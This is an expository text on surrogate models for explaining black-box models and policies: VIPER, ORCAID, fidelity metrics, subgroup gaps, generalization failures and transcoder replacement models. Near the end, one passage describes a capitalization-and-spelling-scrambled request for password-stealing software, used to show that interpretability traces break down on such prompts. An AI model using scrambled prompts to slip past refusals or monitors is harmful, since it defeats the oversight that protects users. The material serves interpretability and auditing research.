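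The weighting also makes trees smaller. On the video game Pong, with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as inputs, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score and DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20 out of 21, they needed 127 and 3,459. Bastani and colleagues wanted small trees mainly because a computer can verify them. On a simpler version of Pong, a tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in 50 trial runs, but a formal check found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. The original network did not have this fault, so it would have been wrong to infer from the tree that f had it.

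### What the weighting leaves out

V and Q count only the stated reward. If a wrong action in some state would harm only what the reward omits, V(s) equals Q(s, a) for every action, so the state's weight is zero and VIPER never samples it to train the tree. The tree is therefore trained without the states that matter most to an analyst who wants a surrogate because the objective is incomplete.

Suppose the insulin policy also decides each hour whether a nurse should take a blood sample, and its reward counts only the hours in which blood sugar is in range. On quiet nights f orders samples anyway and wakes the patient, which has almost no effect on the reward. Among 10,000 collected hours, let the invented weights be:

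| Hours | Number | Weight | Share of data before weighting | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet nights | 3,000 | 0.01 | 30% | 0.5% |
| Blood sugar falling fast | 500 | 5 | 5% | 43% |
| All others | 6,500 | 0.5 | 65% | 56% |

A small tree fitted to the weighted data will include almost no questions about quiet nights, so a doctor who reads it won't learn that f wakes patients unnecessarily. The analyst can raise the share of quiet nights to 6.4% by drawing a fifth of the data without weights. The analyst can also fit a second tree with plain DAgger and look for rules that appear in only one of the trees. The second tree will need more nodes because it also has to copy choices that make no difference to anyone.

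Some policies give a probability for each action but no Q. For these, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability in place of Q, so the weight depends on how low a probability f gives its least likely action. Because f learned these probabilities from the reward, they can have the same gap as the reward.

The 2018 experiments include a real omission of this kind. VIPER's cart-pole tree and the network it copied both earned the full 200 points, but neither was stable, meaning neither would bring the pole to rest at its goal. The reward required only that the pole stay above a certain height. Bastani and colleagues discovered the instability when they tried to prove stability, a criterion they could write down. They solved the problem by copying a different controller that was designed to be stable, and then proved stability for a tree with three nodes and a linear formula in each leaf.

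### Larger problems and ORCAID

Even VIPER's trees are often too big to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always trace the path behind a decision in such a tree, but people cannot work through a deep tree themselves. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees are also larger than their performance requires. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) have about 1,800 questions per agent at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20, which may suit a verification program but not a reader.

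In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) tried to shrink surrogates for policies with continuous actions by changing the form of the model. Each question in the tree compares a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold, and each leaf holds a linear formula for the action. The algorithm then merges neighbouring leaves that have similar formulas and writes the result as rules. It runs inside a DAgger loop that keeps only the states where the surrogate's action is far from f's. The loop stops if the reward falls, so the stated reward still influences which surrogate the analyst gets.

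They compared ORCAID with ordinary trees and with Cubist, which produces rules with linear formulas, on nine simulated control tasks. Rewards are percentages of the original policy's reward, averaged over nine runs:

| Task | ORCAID reward | Size | Tree reward | Size | Cubist reward | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98% | 24 | 99% | 185 | 97% | 49 |
| Pendulum | 92% | 59 | 93% | 1,625 | 95% | 250 |
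| Lunar Lander | 90% | 316 | 39% | 4,099 | 88% | 1,161 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 84% | 19 | 85% | 848 | 82% | 27 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103% | 146 | 5% | 4,147 | 69% | 1,595 |
| Reacher | 80% | 457 | 56% | 3,328 | 81% | 4,820 |
| Swimmer | 90% | 62 | 95% | 2,384 | 101% | 2,761 |
| Hopper | 89% | 720 | 17% | 4,238 | 86% | 850 |
| Half Cheetah | 78% | 3,215 | 47% | 6,032 | 85% | 7,500 |

ORCAID was the smallest of the three on every task and usually kept most of the reward. Size here counts parameters, including the depth of every leaf in an ordinary tree, so these sizes are not comparable with VIPER's node counts. On Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, the ordinary tree's mean squared error against f was 0.056 and ORCAID's was 0.051, but the tree kept 17% of the reward and ORCAID kept 89%. A fourth method, RuleFit, had a larger error than either (0.077) but kept 85%.

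The evidence that people can read ORCAID's rules is weaker. Six language models, rather than people, scored the surrogates on 15 questions about clarity. They favoured ORCAID over the ordinary tree every time on seven tasks, but only half the time on Hopper and Half Cheetah, where ORCAID's surrogates were largest. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave a human study for later. A doctor might well have more trouble than a language model in questioning a weighted sum of five inputs.

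Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also used the rules to look for left-right faults like the one the cart-pole tree exposed. They took a rule from the surrogate, flipped the sign of one or more inputs in its conditions, and made the original policy follow the flipped rule wherever it applied. If the reward rose, the original policy had been handling those mirrored states badly. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, 61% of these searches found an improvement, and the largest was 4.2%. The search can only find faults that lower the stated reward, so it would not have revealed that the insulin policy woke patients at night.

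## Measuring how closely the surrogate matches

An analyst can put a policy's surrogate in control and measure the reward it earns, which is how the large difference between the two cart-pole trees showed up. The readmission network only returns scores, so the analyst must compare the outputs of f and g on held-out records. Some of the usual measures of agreement can be high even for a surrogate that has learned almost nothing.

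### Scoring one tree several ways

Take an invented test in which the analyst runs the network and a tree on 1,000 held-out patients:

| | Tree: high | Tree: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network: high | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Network: low | 25 | 875 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The agreement rate used in earlier examples is 95% here. To compute the F1 score, the analyst treats "high" as the positive answer. The tree and the network each rate 100 cases high, with 75 in common, so F1 is 0.75. Poyiadzi and colleagues instead give two rates, the share of the black box's positive answers that the surrogate reproduces (75% here) and the same share for negative answers (97%).

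A surrogate that rated every patient low risk would agree with the network on 90% of patients without asking a single question. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) defines it through the agreement to expect from two models that give each answer as often as these do, but independently of each other:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the expected one. Both models rate 10% of patients high, so p_e is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, and kappa is 0.13/0.18, or about 0.72. The three measures rank some useless surrogates quite differently:

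| Surrogate | Agreement | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tree | 95% | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Always low | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| High for a random 10% | 82% | 0.10 | 0 |

F1 penalizes a surrogate for always giving the common answer here only because "high" is the rare one. If the network rated 90% of patients high, a surrogate that always answered "high" would have an F1 of 0.95. The diabetes forest that Bastani and colleagues copied had an F1 of 0.24 against the true diagnoses. In their data, 11.8% of patients had diabetes, and rating everyone high risk on a test set with that share would give an F1 of 0.21. A perfect copy of the forest would have a fidelity of 1 but would be hardly better than that rule at finding diabetes.

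For numerical scores, the basic measure is the mean squared difference between g and f. Burger interprets this using the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). If f gave each patient's true probability of coming back, which it may not, forecasting with g instead would raise the expected Brier score by exactly (g(x) − f(x))². For patient 9, the network predicts 0.58, so a tree that predicts 0.30 would add 0.078.

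A squared difference of 0.01 is hard to judge by itself, so Burger compares it with the difference that some simpler reference model r would have:

$$\mathrm{skill}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(g(x)-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x)-f(x))^2\big]}$$

Burger calls this Target-Model Skill. It is 1 for an exact copy, 0 for a surrogate only as good as the reference, and negative for a worse one. If r always predicts f's average, skill is the same as R-squared. Kappa also has this form, with a random guesser as the reference. The tree disagrees with the network on 5% of patients and the guesser disagrees on 18%, so kappa is 1 − 0.05/0.18, which is again 0.72. An analyst can also choose a stronger reference, such as a tree with one question. If that tree already agreed with the network on 92% of patients, the larger tree would remove only three eighths of the remaining disagreement, which may not be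 worth the extra reading.

Measures based on labels ignore each model's confidence. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of two models that assign probabilities of 0.99 and 0.65 to the same answer. Their labels match, although the probabilities are far apart.

Two models may also agree simply because both are right. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) makes this point about models with 95% accuracy, whose high raw agreement mostly reflects correct answers. To correct for this with yes-or-no answers, the analyst replaces p_e with the agreement expected if the two models made their errors independently, which is a_f a_g + (1 − a_f)(1 − a_g) for accuracies a_f and a_g. Applying this correction to Craven and Shavlik's results from the 1990s gives a score of 0.79 on the heart data, where the expected agreement is 71.9% and the observed agreement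 is 94.1%. The score is only 0.27 on the promoter data, where the expected agreement is 80.5% and the observed agreement is 85.7%. The promoter tree had therefore picked up little of the behavior peculiar to its network, which is the behavior an analyst would want to see when looking for the network's own faults.

### The inputs behind the score

Burger's experiments show how strongly a score can depend on the test inputs. Burger trained a small neural network on a toy problem with two inputs and picked 50 points close to its decision boundary. Around each point, Burger fitted a logistic model and tested it on fresh points scattered around the same target:

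| Distance from the target | Share of test points | Squared difference | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The baseline here is a constant prediction. The overall squared difference averages the regional differences, weighted by each region's share of test points, so distant points contribute most to it. The 0.74 would therefore be misleading to someone who wanted to know how the network treats cases very close to the target. The gap may be smaller for targets far from the boundary, where a network's output tends to change more slowly.

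Generated test inputs can also be impossible. Burger added random noise to five numerical items in census records, and about 73% of the results broke a physical constraint, mostly because capital gains or losses became negative. If someone has no capital gains or losses, symmetric noise makes each figure negative half the time, so at least one is negative in 75% of draws. Noise that preserved the correlations between items did no better, but resampling from the 150 nearest real records produced no violations. A fidelity score computed on the noisy records would mostly measure how well the surrogate matches the model on impossible inputs.

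### Confidence intervals and subgroups

With n independent test records and an agreement rate F, the standard error of F is about √(F(1 − F)/n). The tree's 95% agreement on 1,000 patients has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from 93.6% to 96.4%. For kappa, F1 or R-squared, the analyst can use the bootstrap, which means drawing 1,000 patients from the test set with replacement, recomputing the measure, repeating this a thousand times, and taking the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. For the tree's kappa, the interval would be roughly 0.65 to 0.80. If some patients have several records, the analyst should sample by patient and keep each patient's records together, because records of the same person are not independent. These intervals are valid only if the test set played no part in choosing the tree. An analyst who tried twenty trees on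 the test set and kept the best one needs fresh records to evaluate it.

A narrow interval around the average can hide large differences between groups. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, proposed two measures. One is the gap between the overall fidelity and that of the worst-served group,

$$\Delta=\max_j\,(F-F_j)$$

and the other is the average difference between pairs of groups. They fitted short trees and additive models to black boxes trained on four datasets, about income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Most of the worst-group gaps in agreement were under two points. On the bar exam data, however, with five racial groups and a neural network as the black box, the worst group was 11.5 points below average for the tree and 13.5 for the additive model.

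Base rates can also make agreement misleading within subgroups. For a tree fitted to a logistic regression on the intensive care data, agreement differed by only 1.2 points between men and women, but the AUC of the tree's ranking, measured against the regression's labels, differed by 8.1 points.

*Context-Adaptive Inference* points out that a single global fit tends to be biased towards a group that dominates the data. But Balagopalan and colleagues found that the worst-served group was not always the smallest, so the analyst should check the large groups too.

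A surrogate can have equal fidelity in every group and still misrepresent the differences between groups. Suppose the network rates 150 of 500 men and 100 of 500 women high risk, a difference of ten percentage points. A tree rates 25 of those 150 men low and 25 additional women high, so it rates 125 of each sex high. It agrees with the network on 95% of men and 95% of women, yet its readers will conclude that the network treats the sexes alike. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the difference between the two models' gaps in high-risk ratings equals the difference between the groups in the surrogate's average signed error, where false highs count as +1 and false lows as −1. Here the average errors are −5 percentage points for men and +5 for women, which accounts for the ten-point gap that the tree fails to show. The analyst should therefore report the signed error for each group alongside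 the agreement.

A simple tree may make this kind of mistake easier to accept. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which students judged simplified tree explanations fairer than explanations of complex models, although the decisions were equally biased.

For numerical outputs, the analyst should report the mean squared difference within each group as well as R-squared. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices from areas in the middle 80% of incomes and fitted a linear surrogate to it. R-squared between the two was about 0.65 in the middle and in the top tenth of incomes, and 0.29 in the bottom tenth. Eshbaugh attributes the drop to the network's nonlinear behaviour there, but R-squared also generally falls when f's outputs vary less within a group. A mean squared difference of 0.01 gives an R-squared of 0.75 where the outputs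 have a variance of 0.04, and zero where the variance is 0.01.

Small groups need their own samples because a general test sample may include too few of their members to measure the match precisely. If 30 of the 1,000 test patients have asthma and the tree matches the network on 24 of them, the match rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 63% to 90%. Narrowing the interval to five points either way takes about 250 patients with asthma. A random sample would need over 8,000 records to include that many, but the analyst can select them directly from the archive.

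### What 97% fidelity can hide

Let A be the cases in which f follows some rule that g lacks, and let p be their share of the test distribution. Write d_A for the rate of disagreement within A and d_rest for the rate elsewhere. Then

$$1-F=p\,d_A+(1-p)\,d_{\text{rest}}\ge p\,d_A\quad\Rightarrow\quad d_A\le\frac{1-F}{p}$$

When F is 97%, the surrogate can disagree with f on at most 6% of the cases affected by a rule that applies to half of all cases, and on at most 30% if the rule applies to a tenth. If a rule applies to 3% of cases or fewer, the surrogate can contradict f on every one of them.

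The damage depends on what each hidden case costs. Let c(x) be the cost to people of f's decision on x that f's own objective leaves out, and let c_max be its largest value. The cost in the cases that the surrogate gets wrong is

$$H=\mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{g(x)\ne f(x)\}\big]\le(1-F)\,c_{\max}$$

Without a limit on c, fidelity puts no limit on H. Suppose a model sorts 100,000 pneumonia patients a year, and its surrogate has 97% fidelity but misses a rule about the 3,000 with asthma. If the rule gives each of them an unnecessary ten-minute phone call, it wastes 500 hours. If it sends them home and raises their risk of death from 7% to 25%, as in the earlier invented figures, it causes 540 deaths. Fidelity is 97% in both cases. The other measures are also high. If f rates 40% of patients high risk, and the surrogate rates those patients and the 3% with asthma high risk, kappa is 0.94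 and F1 is 0.96.

Fidelity counts every mismatch equally, so it too is an objective that may omit what people care about. The analyst can rarely write down c(x) for every patient, but rough knowledge of it can help.

A doctor may know that wrongly sending someone home is about twenty times worse than a needless admission, without suspecting a problem in any particular group. The analyst can then assign a penalty of 20 to each case that f sends home and the surrogate admits, and 1 to the reverse. The tree that misses the asthma rule has an average penalty of 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 per patient. Another tree of the same size might include asthma but drop a different question, and so send home some patients whom f admits. If these make up 8% of all patients, its average penalty is 0.08. The second tree is therefore better on the weighted measure, even though its plain fidelity is lower, at 92% compared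 with 97%.

Another remedy is to set a minimum for each group, such as 90% agreement in every group of 100 or more patients who share a diagnosis. The tree that misses the asthma rule fails this test because it has 0% agreement in the asthma group, however small a share of all patients that group is. If 300 groups all just meet the minimum and each test has a 5% error rate, about 15 will fail by chance, so the analyst should retest each failure on new records. To get enough cases, the analyst can sample each rare group separately and then calculate the ordinary score as a weighted average, here 0.03 × F_asthma + 0.97 × F_others. The weighting corrects the overall score for oversampling in the test, but oversampling in the data used to fit the tree can still distort the tree.

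Balagopalan and colleagues tried to close the gaps between groups by refitting their trees on data with equal numbers from every group, but the gaps did not shrink significantly on most datasets. This may be partly because a tree at its size limit can add a question for one group only by removing one elsewhere. They had more success with LIME, the local method, when they fitted each explanation twice and gave extra weight the second time to the inputs that the first fit got wrong. With neural networks as the black boxes, this reduced the gaps on three of the four datasets, but gaps of one or two points remained.

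The analyst can also read the mismatched cases. At 97% fidelity, there are only 30 among 1,000 test patients, so if all 30 have asthma, a doctor can notice this without a list of groups to check. If there are too many mismatches to read, the analyst can fit a second small tree that predicts where f and g disagree.

### Same answers, different reasons

A surrogate may give the same answer as f but base it on a different part of the record. Patient 1, with a recent hospital stay and nine medicines, is high risk according to both the network and the three-question tree. Deleting the recent stay changes the tree's answer to low, but suppose it only lowers the network's score from 0.81 to 0.78. The tree then matches the network on patient 1 for the wrong reason. Comparing outputs on real records might never reveal this, especially if recent stays are correlated with whatever the network does use.

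Attribution fidelity measures how closely two models agree on such changes. For smooth models, one can compare slopes. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) defines an "explanation gap" as the squared difference between the gradients of f and its surrogate, taken over the inputs, and notes that the two models' explanations can differ arbitrarily far. For example, if f(x) = g(x) + 0.01 sin(1000x), the outputs never differ by more than 0.01, but the slopes differ by up to 10. A tree's slope is zero almost everywhere, so for trees it is better to change an item and compare how much each model's output jumps.

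The largest direct comparison of the two kinds of fidelity comes from Meta. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, asked whether a language model that anyone can open up can explain one that is available only through a paid service. They used eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families and 3,270 questions from BoolQ, a test in which each question about a short passage is true or false. A model's output on a prompt x is its log-odds,

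$$\ell(x)=\log P(\text{true}\mid x)-\log P(\text{false}\mid x)$$

and the attribution of a sentence i is the change when they delete it, Δℓ(x, i) = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without i). For a surrogate S and a target T, the two measures are squared correlations:

$$F_{\text{pred}}=r^2(\ell_S,\ell_T),\qquad F_{\text{attr}}=r^2(\Delta\ell_S,\Delta\ell_T)$$

Across all 55 pairs of models, the median prediction fidelity was 0.718 and the median attribution fidelity was 0.451. Prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity for every pair. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered attribution fidelity to 0.168.

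Part of the gap comes from the base-rate problem in another form. Suppose two models both average +5 on true statements and −5 on false ones, with a standard deviation of 2 around each average, and the variation around the averages is completely unrelated between them. Their squared correlation over equal numbers of true and false statements is still (25/29)², or 0.74, because both know the answers. Attributions are differences, so a constant shift between true and false statements cancels out. Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the correct answer held fixed:

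| Questions | Median prediction fidelity | Median attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer true | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer false | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Answer true, both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Answer false, both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap between agreement on answers and agreement on reasons nearly closes when the answer is fixed, and it reverses among questions that both models get right. The last two rows exaggerate the reversal somewhat because they include only questions on which both models lean the same way, which narrows the range of log-odds and lowers the correlation. Agreement on reasons is moderate throughout, and 0.718 seems to reflect mostly shared knowledge of the answers, so the first row alone overstates how much more the models agree on answers than on reasons.

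Random variation doesn't explain why attribution fidelity is so far below 1. When Chlenski and colleagues reran the same models, the results implied that any pair could reach a fidelity of at least 0.913 if noise were the only source of disagreement. Shuffling one model's attributions among sentences with the same role and position, in prompts where the models gave the same answers, reduced fidelity to 0.175.

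Pairs with higher prediction fidelity usually had higher attribution fidelity, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Prediction fidelity was therefore a good way to choose among candidate surrogates, even though it overstated how well the chosen one would explain the target. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) found no such consistent relation among five pairs of agent models. Some small models that often chose different actions from the target were better at identifying the sources behind its actions. However, that study scored attributions against sources marked by outside annotators, not against the target's own responses to deletions.

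The results in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) look more favourable. On computer science questions, LIME explanations from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly predicted the behaviour of a 32-billion-parameter one 82% of the time, compared with 89% for the larger model's own explanations and 61% for those from the smallest Qwen model. These percentages are not corrected for chance, so they can't be compared with Meta's correlations.

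The surrogates in the Meta study are other language models. They are not simple and were not fitted to the target's outputs, so 0.718 and 0.451 do not indicate what a decision tree would score. The method still applies to trees because both measures need only outputs, and one finding about errors applies too. When a target model answered wrongly and Qwen 2.5-14B answered correctly, the same sentence had the most influence on both answers only 40–49% of the time, even on questions where Qwen's answer depended heavily on one sentence. When both gave the same wrong answer on such questions, the most influential sentence matched 66–80% of the time. A surrogate that is right where f is wrong explains f's errors poorly, which is a reason to fit trees to f's outputs rather than to the true outcomes.

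For the hospital's tree, the analyst can delete each diagnosis in turn from the records of patients who have it, and compare how often the network's answer changes with how often the tree's does. In the asthma example, deleting asthma changes the network's answer for every patient with asthma and never changes the tree's. The network's asthma rule was not visible in the overall fidelity of 97%, but this test reveals it even if nobody suspected asthma. With 300 diagnoses and 250 patients for each, the test takes 150,000 runs of the network, which is feasible on the hospital's own computers. The test can still miss a rule if the network can detect asthma from other items, such as an inhaler prescription, so the analyst should also delete closely related items together.

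## Testing the surrogate on unfamiliar inputs

A held-out test set comes from the same archive as the records used to fit the tree, so close agreement between the tree and the network on that set is evidence only about patients like those in the archive. For example, the hospital's tree rates every patient over 80 with no recent stay as high risk. That includes a patient of 104, even if nobody in the archive was older than 97. The tree applies a rating based on people in their eighties, but the network's score at 104 could be almost anything.

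How far the match can fall depends on how much more common the new inputs become. Let F be the fidelity on the old distribution P, let P′ be the new distribution, and let B be the largest value of P′(x)/P(x). Then

$$\Pr_{x\sim P'}[g(x)\ne f(x)]\le B\,(1-F)$$

Suppose a tree with 97% fidelity lacks a question about asthma, and the hospital opens a chest clinic where 30% of patients have asthma instead of 3%. B is then 10, so the tree may disagree with the network on up to 30% of the clinic's patients, a limit it reaches if all its mismatches are patients with asthma. If the tree is used on a kind of patient who never appeared in the archive, B is infinite and the formula sets no limit.

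An incomplete objective often causes harm on unfamiliar inputs, because situations that nobody considered when setting the objective are usually missing from the archive too.

### The nested-bracket experiments

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured how well simplified networks match their originals on new kinds of input. (This is not the Friedman who devised function trees.) They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on sequences of nested brackets. The sequences used 20 kinds of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still open. After training on 200,000 sequences, the networks faced three kinds of test:

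| Test set | What is new | Accuracy of the original network |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures | The kinds of bracket, but not the order of opening and closing | 100% |
| Unseen structures | The order of opening and closing | Nearly 100% |
| Unseen depths | Nesting up to 20 levels deep | About 75% |

At each position, a transformer's attention compares a list of numbers, the query, with another list, the key, for each earlier position, and draws information mainly from the positions whose keys match best. In these networks, the first layer computes how deeply nested each position is, and the second layer uses that depth to find the bracket that needs closing. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer in three ways. The first projects the queries and keys onto the few directions in which they varied most over 1,000 training sequences. The second sorts them into clusters and replaces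 each one with the centre of its cluster. The third, one-hot attention, needs no data and makes each position attend only to its best-matching key.

With four dimensions left, the projected version matched the original's predictions on nearly 100% of familiar structures. On unseen structures, the original remained almost perfectly accurate, but the projected version disagreed with it much more often. Clustering caused a similar drop in agreement. The familiar test sequences had at most 30 brackets, so Friedman and colleagues split the unseen structures at 32 brackets. The shorter group also had errors, so length alone does not explain them.

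One-hot attention matched the original everywhere except on unseen depths, where it was slightly more accurate. In some deep sequences, the original gave the right bracket its highest attention score but spread too much attention over other brackets. One-hot attention avoided the resulting mistakes by putting all the attention on the highest-scoring bracket.

For someone looking for faults, a surrogate that does better than f is more dangerous than one that does worse. If the surrogate does worse, the reader may suspect a fault that f doesn't have, but running f will show that it isn't there. If the surrogate does better, its rule looks sensible and the reader has no reason to run f. For example, a doctor who reads that everyone over 80 is high risk will probably not check what the network predicts for a 104-year-old.

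The projected version failed because it kept coarse information about depth, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions. For example, after `([{}` the next bracket to close is `[`, at depth 2. A network that distinguished only odd from even depths would still find it, because `[` is the only opening bracket at an even depth. After `([{<>}` the next bracket to close is again `[`, but the same network would select the later `<`, at depth 4, and predict the wrong bracket.

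Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations for such losses. The first is that the projection came from training sequences with no deep nesting, so including deeper sequences might have helped. The second is that a feature can matter on new inputs even if it accounts for little of the variation between queries and keys. A method that keeps only the strongest features will drop such a feature, just as a small tree drops a question about a rare diagnosis.

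These simplified networks kept most of the original's parts rather than being surrogates fitted to its outputs. They therefore had a better chance than a decision tree of behaving like the original on new inputs.

### From brackets to code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with larger transformers that predict the next character in a computer program. They trained the transformers on Java functions with at most three levels of nesting, then used projection to simplify one attention head (a unit that does one set of query-key comparisons) at a time. Among characters that the original model predicted correctly, the simplified model's predictions matched the original's more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the training data. The difference was statistically significant at every level of simplification.

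On Java functions with deeper nesting, there was no visible gap. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in code written by people, the surrounding text gives other clues to the right bracket.

The gap was larger for words that had already appeared in the function. Simplifying one head lowered agreement on these words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unseen language. That head seemed to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next, which requires precise matching. The gap was smaller for spaces and Java keywords, which depend more on nearby text.

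A third task, converting instructions such as "turn thrice" into lists of commands, also gave mixed results. The surrogate's agreement with the black-box model held steady when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations, but fell slightly when the command lists were longer than in training. An analyst therefore can't assume that a result for one kind of unfamiliar input applies to others.

### Replacement models for language models

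Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time and warned that simplifying many at once might cause larger shifts. Researchers have since simplified many components of large language models at once by building replacement models, which are copies of a network with some internal parts swapped for more readable ones. Each transformer layer usually has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. MLP neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things.

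Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, work from the AI company Anthropic, replaced the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output by way of a large set of "features", of which only a few are active at a time. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "say a number ending in 5". In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the network's internal state at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

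$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\,a^{k}$$

Here x^ℓ is the network's internal state at layer ℓ, a^ℓ holds the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ^ℓ is the predicted output of the layer's MLP. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ^ℓ and the true output y^ℓ, summed over layers, plus λ times a penalty on active features. This is the usual surrogate objective, except that it penalises feature activity instead of the number of nodes.

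Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement model in place of an 18-layer language model. Their largest transcoder had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active for each token (a word or piece of a word). The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They tested only prompts that the original had completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the two would probably agree more often on easier text.

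Small errors add up because the transcoder was trained on the original model's internal states, but in the replacement model its later layers receive states altered by its earlier errors. A surrogate for a policy has the same problem when its mistakes lead to situations that never arose under f. A transcoder can be close to the original at every layer and still change many predictions. If each of 17 layers independently had a 4% chance of changing the prediction, half of all predictions would change, though real errors are not independent.

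To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version. They run the original on the prompt and record how far the transcoder's prediction is from the true MLP output at every layer and position. They then add these differences back as constants, and they also fix the attention patterns and the scaling factors that the network uses to normalise its internal states. At each layer the corrected output is

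$$\hat y^{\ell}+\big(y^{\ell}-\hat y^{\ell}\big)=y^{\ell}$$

so the corrected version matches the original exactly on that prompt. It would do so with any transcoder, however bad. If the transcoder always returned zero, the constants would simply contain the whole MLP output. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, use the same construction for an image generator, where it is exact for one prompt at one step of producing the image.

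An exact match on one prompt therefore does not show whether the replacement model would respond to a change as the original does. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same small change inside both models. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions), but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. They also caution that a transcoder with no error on its training data could still have learned a different function, and so have large errors on unfamiliar inputs.

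### Fidelity figures from 2026

Some later figures are much higher than 50%. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied four Qwen-3 language models using a separate transcoder for each layer. The replacement models' top prediction matched the original's 97.3–98.7% of the time, or all but two to four of 150 prompts for each model (50 for each of three tasks). But the prompts all followed a few fixed templates, and in one task the model only had to choose between four words, such as ADD and DELETE. Mao and colleagues also don't specify whether they included the one-prompt corrections. Including them would make a near-perfect match automatic.

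*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports R-squared values typically between 0.89 and 0.95 for image models, but these measure how well the surrogate reproduces internal values, not final answers. A surrogate can do better on one and worse on the other. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of a language model and adjusted the result with one trained linear map. This copy matched the original's output probabilities more closely than transcoders did, although it reproduced the internal values less well.

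Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how the MLPs and their transcoders respond to tiny changes in their input. In one Gemma model, the cosine similarity between the two sets of responses was only about 0.3, even on ordinary text. A transcoder can therefore predict an MLP's output fairly well for one input but diverge from it when that input changes slightly.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) gives a more encouraging result about compounding errors. It used transcoders to approximate the differences between a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and its base model. Replacing only some layers always changed the output less than replacing all of them, so the errors inside the network were no larger than the error in the final output.

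### When a replacement model lacks a mechanism

If an investigator suspects that a language model uses an objectionable rule but can't find the rule in its replacement model, the language model may still use it, because replacement models miss several kinds of mechanism.

The transcoder may have no feature for an unfamiliar input. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled capitals and spelling, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. When they tried to trace the refusal, they found almost nothing at the scrambled words except error corrections, which have no readable meaning. The prompt was unlike typical text, so the transcoder predicted the network's activity badly. Someone investigating misuse would often work with prompts of this kind.

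A mechanism can also run through attention, which the one-prompt method holds fixed. When Haiku correctly chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the trace led back to the option marked B but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. The trace also omits inactive features, even if their inactivity explains the answer. For instance, Haiku has features for "can't answer", and it may make up an answer because something else suppressed them.

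The training objective can also lead a surrogate to omit steps in the original computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested a small network whose true computation was known. The transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same answers, and common penalties on active features encouraged this. An investigator would not have found the middle step in the transcoder, although the original network depended on it.

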